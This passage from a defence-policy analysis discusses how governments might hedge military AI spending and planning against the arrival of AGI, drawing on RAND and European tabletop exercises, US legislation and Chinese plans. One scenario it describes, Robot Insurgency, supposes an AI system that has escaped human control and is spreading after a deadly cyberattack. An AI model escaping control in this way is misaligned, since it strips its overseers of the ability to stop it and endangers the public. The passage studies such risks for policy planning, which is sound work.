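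Other spending is poorly suited to a hedge because half the funding may bring much less than half the benefit. This may be true of a race to develop AGI, if the country that comes second gets almost nothing. A half-funded training programme may also fail, if units learn a new way of fighting but never get enough equipment to practise it.

Money is the other difficulty. In its 2027 request, the Pentagon tried to avoid choosing between AI and weapons by asking for much more for both. The request of about $1.5 trillion was 42% more than the year before and covered the F-47 and the B-21 bomber as well as AI and data infrastructure, according to the Pentagon's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drone production.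 The administration put both sums in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

That package is now in trouble. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk of a year-long continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly continues the previous year's spending. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, says that Congress is out of time for reconciliation and that the final budget will probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 23 November 2026).

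The United States could still afford $46 billion for AI infrastructure as a hedge, which would be less than 5% of a $1 trillion budget, but it would have to give up something else. The Senate committee's bill, for example, has almost the same amount, $47.2 billion, for munitions, and the war with Iran has left American stocks badly depleted.

### Rehearsing the day after AGI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Day After AGI" exercises, which RAND runs to find out what officials would want to know and do in an AGI crisis. Ten to 16 participants play the president's senior national security advisers for two hours, in a scenario usually set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and they argue about what to recommend. They then get a second briefing, usually with worse news, and have to decide again. Notetakers record which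 judgments divided the participants and which capabilities and plans the participants wished they had. RAND had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios by the time it published its first results, according to Girven, who works on the project.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of a scenario called Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. In the first half, American intelligence agencies say China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has already crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

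The players often recommended investment and looser energy rules to help American companies go faster. Some also suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Beyond that, their advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought it would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and accepted that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

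The players had no reliable way to settle these disagreements. They could not tell whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company really had AGI. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last, and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies.

These exercises are better evidence of what an American government would lack than of what AGI would do. The scenario assumes a crisis, so it can't be used to judge how likely one is. All the players act as advisers to the American president, so the exercise also can't show how China's leaders would respond to an American programme. Many players are researchers. In four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and 17 were current or former officials.

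Robot Insurgency shows why better information could be more useful than a prepared list of responses. Its scenario begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players wanted to prepare for a war over Taiwan if China was responsible, but if an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to stop it spreading. The United States could hardly do both at once, so players first needed to know who or what was behind the attack.

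European officials ran into similar problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large cyberattacks. The government had backed the company that made FlowGPT, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion. The officials also had to rely on the company's account of the model's risks. They spent time arguing about whether the attacks counted as a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree in advance on the threshold for one.

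In spring 2025, the Canadian research institute CIGI and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister, ran a full-day exercise with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of that exercise. Canada and most European countries have little chance of winning a race for AGI, so for them preparation means protecting their own networks, securing access to allies' models and deciding what they would do if an ally or an enemy suddenly pulled ahead.

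### What the United States and China are planning for

The US defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the committee to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether rivals are pursuing it, and study how it would affect commanders. The committee also has to write a policy for adopting AI more advanced than any that exists and plan defences against an enemy's use of it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

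This mandate suits a hedge because it covers both the arrival of AGI and the work of adopting it, but the committee has few resources. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting every three months, so it might meet just three or four times before its report is due. By 30 June, no public document showed that the committee existed, though this may mean little because the Pentagon did not have to announce it. Busy senior officials may also leave the work to subordinates who can write a report without the authority to change budgets.

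In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Jim Banks accepted that AI progress might be fast or slow and asked for a briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). His questions for the committee include whether AI research could speed itself up enough to give one side a lasting lead, and whether the United States would notice if China did this in secret.

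Other American rules could miss the systems that matter most. The same act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to create a standard way of assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. It counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have far fewer users. For example, a model used by 40 codebreakers could change a war but would not count as major.

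A House proposal, Harrigan's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would go further. It called for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to define several tiers of AGI, run wargames, write crisis plans and consider whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a highly secure project. Defining tiers would be better than planning for a single arrival date, because a system could reach the tier that matters for cyberwar years before the one that matters for finding submarines. In mid-November Congress had still not agreed on the bill the amendment would change.

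China's public plans put adoption first. The AI+ plan, which its State Council published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% "penetration" of new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, as GenAI.mil's user numbers do, so China could meet them without making its army better at fighting. The military benefit would come mostly from more trained engineers and better factories, as Ding and Dafoe describe.

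China may also be hedging. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's. Webster thinks China might be considering an enormous data centre for AGI at its "Beijing Military City" complex. China could follow a public adoption plan while running a secret AGI project, so its published targets are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders expect.

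### Measures that help under every view

Some preparations would be useful whether change came suddenly, gradually or in one mission at a time:

- Governments can hire people able to test frontier models for themselves. They would expose a false claim of AGI, spot a jump in one skill, and tell an armed force which ordinary tools were worth adopting.
- They can protect power grids, military communications and the AI models themselves from hackers. Players in Robot Insurgency favoured stronger cyberdefence whoever had carried out the attack.
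- They can train and recruit more AI engineers, whom a country needs to build AGI and also to adopt anything less powerful.
- They can arrange in advance how to work with AI companies in a crisis, including who may see secret information and who can order a model offline.
- They can keep talking to rivals about AI. CNAS recommends putting AGI on the agenda of the talks that the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up in May 2026.

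Planners can take all of these measures without agreeing on what AGI is. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting that included two members of Congress. Participants disputed the concept of AGI but broadly agreed that the risks come from growing abilities and do not depend on a single milestone.

Such measures, which planners often call "no-regret", still cost money and can have drawbacks. For example, Robot Insurgency players wanted a way to shut down hijacked robots and vehicles, but worried about its effects on security and civil rights. An enemy who took control of the shutdown mechanism could stop the same machines in a war.

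Hedging also means starting some slow preparations well before anyone knows whether they are necessary. Grid connections, secure buildings and staff with security clearances can take years to arrange, so a government that waits for proof of a threshold will get them too late. Governments can delay a larger share of their chip purchases, because newer chips will be better.

### Signs that should change the plan

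A sign is useful if it is much more likely under one view than the other. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a threshold at 40%, which favours the hedge in the decision table. A sign that is three times as likely if a threshold is coming raises that chance to 67%, enough to favour racing. A sign that is three times as likely if no threshold is coming lowers the chance to 18%, enough to put adoption first. But a sign that is only one and a half times as likely if a threshold is coming raises the chance to 50%, which still favours the hedge.

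By this standard, both shocks in Two Moonshots are weak signs that a threshold is near. A company that wants government money has reason to say it has built AGI whether or not one is. A $200 billion Chinese programme would show what Chinese leaders believed, but they could be wrong, and American companies already spend more than that on AI computing in a year.

Better signs measure the links on which the views disagree:

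| Sign | If a threshold is coming | If change is gradual | If missions change separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research after AI does most of it | Keeps increasing | Levels off | Increases mainly where results are easy to check |
| Time from a model's release to its use in realistic exercises | Falls sharply for almost every task | Stays long | Falls for some tasks, such as hacking |
| Results in wargames against a free-thinking opponent | Sudden gains in many missions at once | Small, steady gains | Sudden gains in one or two missions |
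| Time rivals need to copy or counter a new advantage | Becomes too long to matter | Stays short compared with adoption | Varies widely between missions |

The speed of research is the most direct sign of an intelligence explosion, but that sign may come late, because accelerating and fading progress can look alike at first. Adoption time is a clearer sign of whether military power will change suddenly, because an army can measure how long it takes to adopt each new model. If adoption still took several years while the models improved enormously, that would be strong evidence against a sudden military change, even if somebody had built AGI.

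No American body clearly has the job of collecting all these signs. President Trump's AI task force, set up for 120 days in October 2026, is developing ways for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Those warnings would help with security, but a company whose research had suddenly doubled in speed, with no accident or break-in, might have nothing to report.

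Pruet and colleagues propose measuring Compute Mobilization Latency, the delay before a government can redirect computing in a crisis, and National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality.

A country can have plenty of computing power but be slow to put it to military use. In an invented example, country A has enough private data centres to devote five units of computing to a war, but needs 90 days of negotiation and security work before it can use them. Country B can provide only three units but needs five days. Thirty days into a crisis, B has done 75 unit-days of work and A has done none. A does not catch up until about day 218. B's smaller but better-organised supply would therefore be worth more in a short war, though A would win a long competition.

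Neither number alone shows which view is right. More computing power supports the threshold view only if it produces decisively better military results. Pruet and colleagues suggest asking whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. If countries with much less computing kept up in weapons research and exercises, that would favour the gradual view. If extra computing helped a lot with codebreaking but hardly at all with logistics, that would favour the mission-by-mission view.

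A short mobilisation time matters most if computing proves decisive, because a rival could then gain a large advantage within days of deciding to seek one. Outsiders might also miss the mobilisation. Banks's letter suggests watching electricity use, cooling, chip shipments and building layouts for signs of secret AI projects. These signs could reveal a new data centre, but they would help much less if a government redirected an existing one, which would look the same and might use about as much electricity as before.
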